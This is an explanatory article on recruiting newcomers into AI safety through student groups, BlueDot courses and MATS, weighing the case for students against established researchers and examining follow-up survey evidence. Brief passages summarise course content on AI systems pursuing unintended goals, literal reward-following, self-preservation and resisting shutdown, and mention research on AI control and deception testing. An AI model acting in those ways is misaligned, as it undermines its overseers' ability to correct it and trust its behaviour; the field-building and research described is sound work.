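# Recruiting newcomers to AI safety: student groups, BlueDot courses and MATS

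## How students and career changers were brought into the field, 2021 to 2022

AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Technical researchers look for ways to train AI systems that do what people intend, a problem known as alignment, and test existing systems for dangerous behaviour. Governance work deals with the laws, international agreements and company policies under which people build and use AI. Many people now in the field entered it through university student groups, a reading course that began in Cambridge in 2021, or MATS, a research fellowship that started later that year.

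The field was tiny when these programmes began. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites earlier counts of about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. For 2022, it lists every organisation in the field and estimates the researchers at each, which gives a total of roughly 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. The range is wide, with the low guesses adding up to 140 people and the high ones to 761. An update by the same author, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), puts the total at about 1,100.

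Field-building is work that increases the number or skill of people in a field, as opposed to doing the field's research or policy work. (Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety and formerly Open Philanthropy, calls it capacity-building.) In 2021, a field-builder could try to recruit established researchers, meaning machine-learning academics and industry scientists who already had publications and a position. Such people bring skill and standing, but the field-builder has to persuade them to leave research that is going well. The field-builder could instead train newcomers, meaning students, recent graduates and career changers with no record of AI safety work, who have less to give up but far more to learn.

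Some organisers chose to recruit students before approaching professors, though they could have done both at once. *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi's 2022 plan for a student group at Stanford, proposed that the group avoid targeted outreach to AI professors who did not share its concerns until it had a more solid reputation. The one exception was asking them for a few minutes at the start of a class. Over the next two years, others in the field disputed putting students first.

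### The multiplier argument

Recruiting takes time that the recruiter could spend on research or policy. The usual defence is the multiplier argument. Suppose a person expects to contribute an amount V over a working life, and spends a small fraction c of that life, perhaps a few months, bringing in a friend of equal ability who then does the same kind of work permanently. Together they contribute (1 − c)V + V, which is nearly 2V.

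The argument assumes that people of similar ability are open to persuasion. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the recruit's work is worth W, recruiting is worthwhile only if pW exceeds cV. W must measure the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what the recruit does and what they would have done anyway. Recruiting a student who would have found the field alone a year later adds one year of work rather than a forty-year career.

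The other premise is that the recruiter's own direct work would not have been worth more than recruiting. The simple formula values every month of a career equally, which is plainly false for a researcher in the middle of an urgent project. An undergraduate who cannot yet do useful research gives up much less by recruiting, which may help explain why students started so many of these programmes.

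### Student groups

Many of the early organisers came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. The movement had more than 80 university groups in 2022. Only about 16 groups ran substantial AI safety activities in the middle of that year, but about 30 did by November.

Student groups mainly ran reading groups. Each week, four to six students read for about two and a half hours, then met for an hour and a half with a facilitator who already knew the readings and led the discussion from a written guide. Nine universities, including Oxford, Harvard and Georgia Tech, ran the Cambridge course locally in this way in spring 2022. At Georgia Tech, the organisers advertised through university mailing lists and gave a free copy of *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to anyone who filled in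 a one-minute form. Thirty-three people took part, about 30 of whom had no previous contact with the effective altruism group. By the organisers' count, about 15 of them planned to work in AI safety at the end of term, which is weak evidence that they later did.

Stanford's organisers had also seen emails announcing an AI speaker bring strangers to the effective altruism group's Monday dinners, while some regular members felt that the group had become only about AI. So in spring 2022 they split off a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. Mukobi's plan for it began with an introductory session very early in the term, before students had filled their timetables. Anyone who came would get free food and books, hear a short talk on the risks of AI, discuss it, and sign up for a reading group on the spot.

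The reading group also served as a filter. Mukobi expected many students to discover that they did not want a career in AI safety, and did not count that as a failure. To keep promising students from drifting away, the plan called for organisers to send reminders a day or two before each meeting and for each member to post a question about the readings in a shared spreadsheet. Students who finished, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organisers would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings, weekly co-working sessions, invitations to retreats, and referrals to internships and jobs. Mukobi roughly estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could look after 16 readers and five core members.

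Much of this was untested, and by June 2023 Mukobi reported that the group had diverged significantly from the plan. The retreats, probably the least obvious part of it, put students in the same house as working researchers for a few days. Conversations there can help students in ways that a term of reading does not. Adam Kaufman, a member of Harvard's reading group, met Buck Shlegeris of the research organisation Redwood at one retreat, applied to MATS, and went on to work at Redwood.

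The format has lasted, with a lighter workload and newer material. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is the spring 2026 curriculum of MIT AI Alignment, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Small sections led by experienced teaching assistants meet weekly for eight weeks, with no work outside the meetings. After a self-paced introduction to machine learning, members discuss how fast AI is advancing, how training can go wrong, and what catastrophes might follow. Later topics include AI control (keeping a system in check even if it is untrustworthy), export controls on chips, and legal liability. The final topic is research and careers in safety.

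### The course: from AGI Safety Fundamentals to BlueDot Impact

The course that these groups borrowed was first created to fix problems with a reading group in Cambridge. Beginners would come to discussions of technical AI safety papers, fail to follow them and not return, while the regulars explained the same basics again and again. There was no textbook, and the standard advice in 2020 was to read through the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher for a call.

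Dewi Erwan, an organiser at the Cambridge effective altruism group, created an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge who had worked on safety at the AI company DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most mental tasks. The course moved online because of the pandemic, and 230 people from around the world applied to its second round. By October 2021, the latest round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, according to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021).

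The organisers sorted participants into groups of four to six by their prior knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. An optional week covered the basics of neural networks. The first half of the course gave three reasons to worry about AI. It is hard to specify a reward that captures what people want, so a system may learn to follow its instructions too literally (a failure of outer alignment). Even with a good reward, training may produce a system with some other goal (a failure of inner alignment). And almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The second half covered remedies, such as learning from human feedback, breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check, and studying how neural networks work internally. Participants then spent a week on governance and several weeks on a project of their own.

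A curriculum of this kind also determines which assumptions beginners absorb. A participant from the first round pointed out that the revised readings on misaligned goals assumed an AGI would pursue large-scale goals. Ngo agreed that the question mattered and swapped in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that argues the point.

Ngo wrote little of the AGISF material. The organiser of RAISE, an earlier project to teach AI safety, concluded that AGISF worked because the Cambridge team assembled existing papers and blog posts and concentrated on delivery, whereas RAISE had tried to create its own lessons. Ngo attributed the course's success to starting from a particular group of people with a problem and asking what would have helped his past self.

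Jamie Bernardi, a physics graduate who had spent two years as a machine-learning engineer, took over running the AI safety courses in 2021. Bernardi (2023) recalls in *Jamie Bernardi*, published in the alumni magazine of St John's College, Cambridge, that he meant to continue his own research as well, but demand for the courses eventually left no time for it. In August 2022 he, Erwan and Will Saunter founded a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. BlueDot Impact said at its launch that they had left the Cambridge effective altruism group to work only on courses.

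For its February to April 2023 round, BlueDot Impact asked participants for about four hours a week over eight weeks, plus a four-week project. Its staff most wanted applicants well placed to do technical alignment research, such as professional software engineers and students of mathematics or computer science, but expected to give a quarter to a half of the places to people from other backgrounds. The courses have since become shorter and more varied, and now take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. Most people start with a course on AGI strategy before they specialise. The courses are free, and BlueDot Impact has trained over 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page.

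### MATS: research under a mentor

Full-time students at Stanford started MATS, then short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, as a side project under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). They wanted to teach people how to do research, which people do not learn just by reading about a research problem. In December 2021 SERI described a six-week trial in which one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, supervised all the participants. At the end, each participant explained and extended a piece of existing alignment research from a list Hubinger had chosen. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for the two-month programme.

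For the summer of 2022, SERI (2022) listed six mentors and asked applicants for knowledge equivalent to completing AGISF, which in effect made the course the entrance requirement for the fellowship. Each mentor wrote the selection questions for their own applicants. Those accepted read about a research agenda for four weeks, spent two weeks on a trial project with the mentor and then, if all went well, worked in Berkeley for eight weeks. They received $6,000 for the preparatory stages and $16,000 at the end, with living costs covered.

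The organisers believed that many capable people stayed out of alignment research simply because they knew no mentors, had no peers to talk to, or could not take the risk. They also considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, so they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. A reader objected that these aims conflicted, since an undergraduate who needed secure summer plans might not apply for a research place that depended on a two-week trial.

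According to MATS, candidates now apply first to broad tracks, such as empirical research, policy or biosecurity, and then to streams, in which one or more mentors lead work on a research agenda. Interviews, coding tests or writing samples may follow. Fellows (older documents say "scholars") work full-time on their own project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. A research manager on the MATS staff helps when the work stalls. Midway through, fellows submit a research plan, and at the end they present their results at a symposium.

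MATS's terms vary by cohort. For summer 2026, it offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing over 12 weeks. For a ten-week autumn cohort, announced for September 28 to December 4, it offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. For the 12 weeks from January 19, 2027, it has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget to as much as $16,000 a month on technical tracks. Each cohort also gets housing, meals and travel. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, and more than 80 percent of those who apply get it.

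### Ryan Kidd's route

Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, went through every stage himself. By the dates he gives, he helped organise the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021, while doing a physics doctorate. He worried first about climate change, then about nuclear winter and, after reading *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, about AI. He took the first AGISF course, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes, and got into the MATS pilot.

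Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the informal pilot ended up with five people, all from the first AGISF course, who spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research. During the project he travelled to Berkeley, met the organisers and gave them recommendations for running the programme. They invited him to help with the next one. Most of the founding team soon moved on, Christian Smith joined, and he and Kidd took over in late 2022.

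Kidd ranks the student group first among the influences on his career, ahead of the book and MATS itself, because it introduced him to AI safety and gave him practice in managing projects. This is one person's recollection, and he was not a typical beginner, since he was well into a doctorate and had three years of organising experience. He also made the career change that the multiplier argument recommends. He trained as a researcher but wanted more contact with people than research gave him, and since 2022 he has placed others with mentors, first as co-executive director of MATS and since 2026 as its chief executive.

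## Newcomers or established researchers: the debate of 2022 to 2024

By 2022 some people in the field thought that newcomers were the wrong audience, or at least that too few field-builders were talking to the scientists building AI.

### The case for established researchers

*Reshaping the AI Industry*, a 2022 essay, makes a detailed case for persuading established AI researchers. It roughly estimates that AI researchers do 49 hours of other work for every hour of safety research. If the people doing the other work spent 2 percent more of their time on safety, they would add 49 × 0.02 = 0.98 hours for each existing hour, nearly doubling the total. Those hours would also come out of capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. Because a few companies and a small number of top researchers account for most of the progress in capabilities, persuading a few of the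 right people could slow it noticeably.

Established researchers will also help decide whether anyone uses the results of safety research. If someone finds a reliable way to align AI systems but it makes training 10 percent more expensive, developers who have never taken the risk seriously may not use it. Professors also teach the next generation, review papers and help decide who gets funding, as Marius Hobbhahn (2022) pointed out in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*. It therefore matters whether they think AI safety is reasonable, even if they never work on it.

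One reader of *Reshaping the AI Industry* objected that winning over the whole industry would only delay the danger, because computing power would keep getting cheaper and somebody would eventually build an unsafe system in a basement. That seems right, but the delay is valuable if researchers use it to solve the technical problem, and an industry that took the risk seriously would have far more people working on that problem.

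Some field-builders wanted to go much further and hold one-to-one conversations with capabilities researchers until most of the world's AI research was safety research. Critics pointed out that more than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019. Including engineers, there were hundreds of thousands of people to talk to, which would take at least that many hours from people who could be doing safety research. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and still disagreed. A clumsy campaign might also put others off the subject, or give reckless people the idea of racing to build AGI.

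The critics also doubted that moving people out of capabilities work would slow it much. If progress in each field grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, one person who switches from capabilities to safety adds about 1/S to safety progress and subtracts about 1/C from capabilities progress, where S and C are the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers. When C is 49 times S, the gain to safety is 49 times the slowdown in capabilities. Field-builders should then recruit whoever will do the most good safety research, and give little weight to what those people would have done otherwise.

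Supporters answered that fewer than 1,000 people, mostly at a few companies and top universities, drive general progress in AI. There were roughly 300 technical safety researchers in 2022, so counting only those who drive progress would cut the ratio of general to safety researchers to about three to one, which makes the slowdown well worth having. But these people are presumably among the hardest to persuade, because they would have to give up the best jobs.

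### The case for newcomers

*Reshaping the AI Industry* itself concedes that experts are hard to persuade. It cites research suggesting that new arguments do little to persuade people who already know a subject well, and that a failed attempt makes the next one harder. Many leading AI researchers had already heard about catastrophic risk and dismissed it, while an undergraduate is more likely to be hearing the argument for the first time.

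Some evidence suggests that people earlier in their careers are more receptive to AI safety. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* (2022) found that researchers with five years of experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, spoke with between 100 and 200 academics and found that bachelor's and master's students were often the most open to the subject, and postdocs and professors the most dismissive.

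Hobbhahn had spoken with only a handful of professors, though, and suggested several explanations for their reactions. Their status depends on their current research, and they have seen earlier waves of enthusiasm about AI come to nothing. Hobbhahn was also much less experienced than they were, so a senior colleague might have had a better reception.

Academic publishing adds a more practical obstacle. A doctoral student needs papers to get a postdoctoral position, and in 2022 many academics considered AI safety too abstract or not serious enough. Hobbhahn found that people often preferred to relabel their existing topic as safety research rather than change it, and he admits he once did this himself. A student who has not yet chosen a topic has less reason to do so.

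The drawback of recruiting newcomers is delay. An undergraduate halfway through a degree may need eight years to finish a doctorate, and by then the most important decisions about AI could already have been made. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models to compare programmes for students with programmes for working researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies these models to student programmes. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by an average machine-learning research scientist on a topic about as relevant to safety as making AI systems hard to fool. Work counts for less if the researcher is weaker, the topic is less relevant or the work is done later.

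By default, the models discount research by 20 percent for each year until it is done, so work eight years away counts for about 17 percent (0.8⁸) as much as the same work today. With this discount, a student group at a top university produces about 140 research years per $1 million, and a safety workshop at NeurIPS about 3,300. Someone who expects later research to be more useful, because there will be more advanced systems to study, could rank the programmes differently.

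These figures are weak evidence. In the same models, a single $5,200 social event at NeurIPS yields 150 research years, which is hard to believe. The models also leave out governance work. But they do show a real crux of the debate, which is that the case for recruiting undergraduates weakens quickly if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

### What field-builders learned by approaching established researchers

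In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates selected 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitations asked about the future of AI without mentioning safety. Few people replied, so those who did were probably friendlier than average.

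Gates presented the researchers with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on both. Doubters often thought that developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work or catch them in testing. Ignorance explains little of this, since 76 percent had heard of AI safety, though only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

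Of the 55 people with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested in working on alignment. Nearly all of those 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates the interest. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said the interview had led them to do something new at work. That is a good result for one conversation, but doing something new at work can be a much smaller step than changing careers.

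Hobbhahn's experience was similar. Academics would agree that AI safety was a serious problem and ask how they could help, but they rarely changed what they did. He stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worked on the problem and suggested projects close to what the listener already knew. For example, he might suggest that someone who trained AI systems with rewards study how to design those rewards. He knew of people who had entered the field after talking to him, but did not say how many.

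He also found that listeners took him less seriously if he began with human extinction. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked roughly 28 researchers, randomly selected from authors at major machine-learning conferences, to rate eight introductory readings and talks. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

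Participants preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how AI systems change as they grow ranked first. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard ranked second to last, and last was a talk on existential risk by Carlsmith, whose work Ngo had added to the AGISF curriculum. Gates and Burns noted that people in effective altruism tended to like both Cotra's essay and Carlsmith's talk. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophical or speculative approaches.

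The exact ranking is less reliable than the broad pattern. Participants all got the readings in the same suggested order and knew who had written them. Gates helped run the study, which is a possible conflict of interest because Gates's own talk ranked second. One reader calculated that chance could easily explain the difference in how much participants liked the talk and Steinhardt's essays. Another noticed that the two least popular items were the most direct about existential risk. A gentler reading might please more researchers but persuade them to work on something less relevant to catastrophe.

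Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that contacted experienced machine-learning professionals to offer them a call about AI safety. A typical call lasted just over half an hour and covered the risks, research directions near the person's own expertise, and possible jobs or funding. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 people. It emailed 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3 percent responded.

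About half of the 311 people called filled in a feedback form straight afterwards, and 78 percent of those (roughly 40 percent of everyone called) said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The acceleration was usually modest. Of the 115 people who had given Arkose feedback at an earlier count, 42 chose an acceleration of one to three months, the most common answer, and only three reported a significant change of trajectory.

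When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or publications, it cited privacy and did not share specific cases, though it published a graph of what people reported after six months. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. Several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their standard but gave little explanation for turning it down. The public data show that some established researchers will take a first step if someone contacts them personally, but not how many went on to leave capabilities research, which was a large part of the reason for approaching them.

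### Criticisms of student groups

Some critics agreed that students were worth recruiting but thought campus clubs were a poor way to do it. Building a community takes organisers a lot of time, and in 2022 one critic guessed that fewer than 1 percent of members would get jobs in AI safety. Organisers might do better to send promising students straight to AGISF and intensive workshops, and spend their own time improving those programmes.

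An organiser at Georgia Tech replied that ordinary AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and that students engage more readily with something local and in person. The two sides differed little in practice, because a group that ran AGISF on its own campus did not have to write a curriculum and could still give students somewhere to meet.

Another complaint was that discussion groups attract the wrong students. A former marketing organiser for Columbia's effective altruism group recalled that posters inviting people to talk about AI had brought in applicants, but not talented machine-learning students. Machine Learning at Berkeley, a general AI club, did attract them. It admitted about 7 percent of applicants, and its 50 members spent 15 unpaid hours a week on courses and on projects that often became published papers. Organisers at the University of Southern California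 tried a safety curriculum full of technical projects and attracted 30 students with strong machine-learning backgrounds in the first semester.

Organisers in Oxford ran research projects too, but only after students had taken AGISF. They worried that if they started with projects, the group would fill with people mainly interested in capabilities and end up training them. One suggested compromise was a demanding technical course, during which organisers could see who cared about the risks before offering them a project. Nobody seems to have compared what students did later under each format.

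In 2023, a former president of Columbia's effective altruism group published the most personal criticism, *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. Three months after getting involved, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue and had no time to read opposing arguments. He went home convinced, and it took him several months to decide that he had mostly deferred to the people around him.

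The former president then saw how a group can select for agreement. At the end of an introductory course, he asked five participants what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced programmes and did not follow up with the other three. A group that does this every term will fill up with people who agree about AI, even if its organisers never change anybody's mind. He suspected that he was overestimating how much organisers influenced participants' beliefs.

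The first person to reply had felt similar pressure, and said that a local group can count new AI safety researchers far more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. The head of university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports these groups, said one of the centre's most common reasons for refusing support was that organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about changing one's life, but wanted students to have other communities to go back to. Both accounts of retreats can be true, since the setting that led Adam Kaufman to a job at Redwood also makes it hard for a beginner to disagree.

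The criticism soon reached a wider public. In July 2023 the Washington Post ran Nitasha Tiku's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, whose subtitle described a billionaire-backed movement recruiting college students. Tiku wrote about the money behind the campus groups and about Mukobi, who had cared mainly about animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. An employee of Open Philanthropy, which had funded such groups, replied in the forum discussion *Washington Post article about EA university groups* that AI could threaten billions of lives and that the students' work was encouraging. This answers the charge that the cause is frivolous, but not the worry that funding shapes students' beliefs. Mukobi's case doesn't settle that question, because AI was also advancing quickly while he was changing his mind.

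Much of this criticism concerned effective altruism groups, where students who signed up to hear about charity might end up hearing about AI. A group devoted to AI safety makes its subject clear from the start, and it may also attract better-qualified students. With similar publicity, MIT's AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as its effective altruism programmes. Participants included around two dozen winners and top performers from international competitions, as well as students with significant research experience. Graduate students and professors were also more willing to get involved.

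But an organiser who had helped to run groups of both kinds admitted that AI safety groups put less emphasis on careful reasoning, and that adding it felt slightly unnatural. Splitting the groups therefore dealt with the mismatch between what students signed up for and what they got, but did not in itself address deference.

### The objection from quality

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem of the field. He argued that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there.

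Wentworth imagines two graduates entering MATS or a similar programme. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He produces modest but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is making progress on something but cannot easily measure whether it makes catastrophe less likely, and over time the field fills with people like him.

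Wentworth put most of the blame on recruitment through effective altruism clubs. He thought the clubs brought in ordinary science and engineering students from ordinary universities, who were not skilled enough to see how to start on the hardest problems. He believed this work required roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, though not the qualifications (he has only an undergraduate degree himself). He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He wanted the field to recruit physicists and give them a community largely separate from the existing one.

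Wentworth does not think a doctorate in machine learning provides the necessary skill either, so this is not an argument for approaching established machine-learning researchers. The story of Alice and Bob does not count specifically against students, because professors also need visible results, and the pressure to publish could push them towards easy problems just as strongly. That leaves the claim about ability, which Wentworth supports mainly with his own impressions.

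A later reviewer of Wentworth's post said he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows, and that much of what he condemned was a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another reviewer found his account of the recruiting pipeline insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth had praised, called his blanket dismissal silly. The organiser argued that demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour may not be deep science, but have probably influenced policy more than deeper work has.

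Wentworth's proposal also has a practical difficulty, which a commenter on his post raised. If good work on hard problems shows no visible results for years, funders have no obvious way to tell it from failure.

In the same discussion, another reader recalled that Ngo had recently tweeted that he regretted making AGISF so accessible. The reader paraphrased him as saying he would now include problem sets hard enough to drive most people away. Ngo replied to explain how to find the tweet and did not dispute the account. Such a course would have sent MATS fewer but technically stronger applicants. It would also have discouraged people suited to governance, who had little need for difficult mathematics.

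Another commenter doubted that skill was the main problem. This commenter knew extremely capable people who had not thought hard about which solutions would help, and so did not consider recruiting bright undergraduates a big mistake. The commenter put more of the blame on AI companies, whose demand for engineers rewards people who can make immediate progress on a problem they are given. Difficult problem sets would select for much the same ability.

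## What became of the participants: results of the follow-up surveys

Hundreds of people who took a BlueDot course or a MATS fellowship now work in AI safety, but this does not show that the programmes put them there, because applicants are usually thinking about the field already. Suppose 100 people take a course and 40 of them have safety jobs two years later. If 35 would have found such jobs anyway, the course redirected five people who had not planned to enter AI safety. At most, it accelerated the other 35, who already meant to enter the field, by helping them get there sooner or better prepared.

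A programme needs to compare its participants with similar people who did not take part to learn how many would have reached the same outcome anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot and MATS, and found that none had published such a comparison. Those that discussed their counterfactual effect had asked participants to judge it themselves. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

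If a redirected participant takes a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, the field gains nothing from the placement. Measuring this means asking employers who else they would have hired, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on it.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact tried to separate redirected from accelerated participants in a follow-up of its 2022 alignment course. Of 450 applicants, 342 received an offer. BlueDot judged from their application forms and CVs that 18 of them already worked in AI safety. About two years later it looked each person up online and sent alumni a survey, and concluded that 123 were now working more or less full-time in the field. (BlueDot gives this as 37 percent of the 342, but it is 36 percent.)

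That is 105 more people than at the start. Twenty of them had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied, because they either planned something else or had no plans. The other 85 already wanted to enter the field and had tentative ideas about how.

The course cost about £150,000, or roughly £440 a student. This comes to £1,430 for each of the 105 additional people, but that figure is right only if none of them would have entered the field without the course. If we count only the 20 redirected people, the cost is about £7,500 each.

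The £7,500 figure is more believable, but BlueDot itself decided who had been redirected. All 20 had applied to a course on AI alignment, so they already had some interest in the subject. BlueDot first writes that most of the 20 would not otherwise be in the field, but writes in its conclusion that none of them would. If the true number were 11, a bare majority, the cost would rise to about £13,700 each.

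On the other hand, these figures understate the course's effect because they leave out the 85 accelerated people. BlueDot did not estimate how much time it saved them. If it saved them six months each, the course added about 43 years of work, which the 20 redirected people would match after a little over two years in the field. The redirected group therefore matters far more over a full career, but the two groups matter about equally if dangerous AI is only two or three years away.

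BlueDot had no reliable record in 2022 of who did the readings or came to the discussions, so some of the 123 may barely have taken the course. The field was also growing quickly, and many of those who applied with plans to join it would presumably have done so without the course.

More recently, BlueDot Impact has advertised that 25 percent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. Thomas-Walters objected that BlueDot did not define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted, or explain its method. The older study is much more useful because readers can see how BlueDot reached its numbers and disagree with them.

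### A closer look at AI Safety Camp

A study of another programme, AI Safety Camp, gives some idea of how far such numbers can fall when examined more closely. The camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024. The evaluators traced 101 people from three past camps and looked for those whose first publications on AI or AI safety came after the camp, not counting work from the camp project itself.

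They found 21 people, then removed anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight, or 7.9 percent, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If none of the non-respondents felt the same way, the share is four of 249 participants, or 1.6 percent.

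Arb Research's best guess was 5 to 10 percent, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. BlueDot's 20 redirected people are 5.8 percent of the 342 it accepted, which is in the same range. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the programmes differ, and both evaluators had to guess from participants' histories what they would have done otherwise. For comparison, Arb Research estimated that funding an existing safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Even the less favourable estimates make recruitment look cheap, provided that the recruits do good work and someone funds it. Arb Research did not assess the quality of the recruits' research.

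### MATS alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46 percent. Of these, 49 percent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent in alignment work. One respondent (1.4 percent) worked on capabilities.

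MATS later corrected its account of alumni doing capabilities work. It had described five people, but two of them had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three had replied too late to be included in the statistics. With those two added, the share doing capabilities work would be about 4 percent (three of 74). Even for these three, "capabilities work" is a loose label. Two worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, at the AI company Anthropic, and one of them combined this with alignment work. The third described working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

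The larger uncertainty comes from the 54 percent who did not reply. A 46 percent response rate means there were about 157 alumni, of whom 56 are known to have been in alignment work. The share of alumni who stayed in the field is about 36 percent if none of the non-respondents did, and about 90 percent if all of them did. The true figure is probably well above 36 percent, since people ignore surveys for many reasons, but people who had left the field had less reason to answer.

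Independent research is also less secure than a job. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. MATS reported that 61 percent of fellows in the spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but only 6 percent were at technical safety organisations. 33 percent were doing independent research, and 17 percent had not found employment by December 2024.

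In a 2025 recruitment notice, MATS gave a higher figure, saying that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security. It repeated "about 80%" for alumni in general when it advertised the summer 2026 programme. MATS did not explain in either notice how it got the number. The figure is much better evidence than the 2024 survey if staff looked up every graduate, including those who would not have replied to a survey, but it has the same weakness if they counted only alumni who chose to respond. MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but it warned in its analysis that the survey was opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people.

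None of these percentages shows how many fellows needed MATS. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thought this might be the most significant result in the report, because people keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Their answer is fair evidence of motivation but weaker evidence that they would have succeeded without MATS, since a keen person may still not find a mentor, and 72 percent of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value.

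Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not expect every placement to be counterfactual. By that standard, a useful survey would measure how much time fellows saved. The closest measure in the 2024 survey is about publications, not jobs. In that survey, 10 percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. MATS also reported that 78 percent thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but it combined these two very different answers into one figure.

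A few alumni could account for much of MATS's effect, but their cases would barely change an average across all fellows. Marius Hobbhahn became a MATS fellow in 2023 and went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of the research organisation Timaeus, says that its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

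### What people in the field credit

Another approach is to ask people already doing useful work how they got there. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving funded. Twenty-five percent named a university group, and 20 percent named the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Only 2 percent named MATS, and 2 percent named the online AGISF course.

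Those last two figures represent six and five people. They provide little evidence about the current programmes, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and had trained few people. University groups had been running for much longer.

The 60 percent figure also has problems. Coefficient Giving recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. It ran the survey under its own name, which may have reminded respondents of the projects it funds. An influence that mattered greatly to someone may still have been replaceable, if that person would have met the same ideas a year later through a friend or a book.

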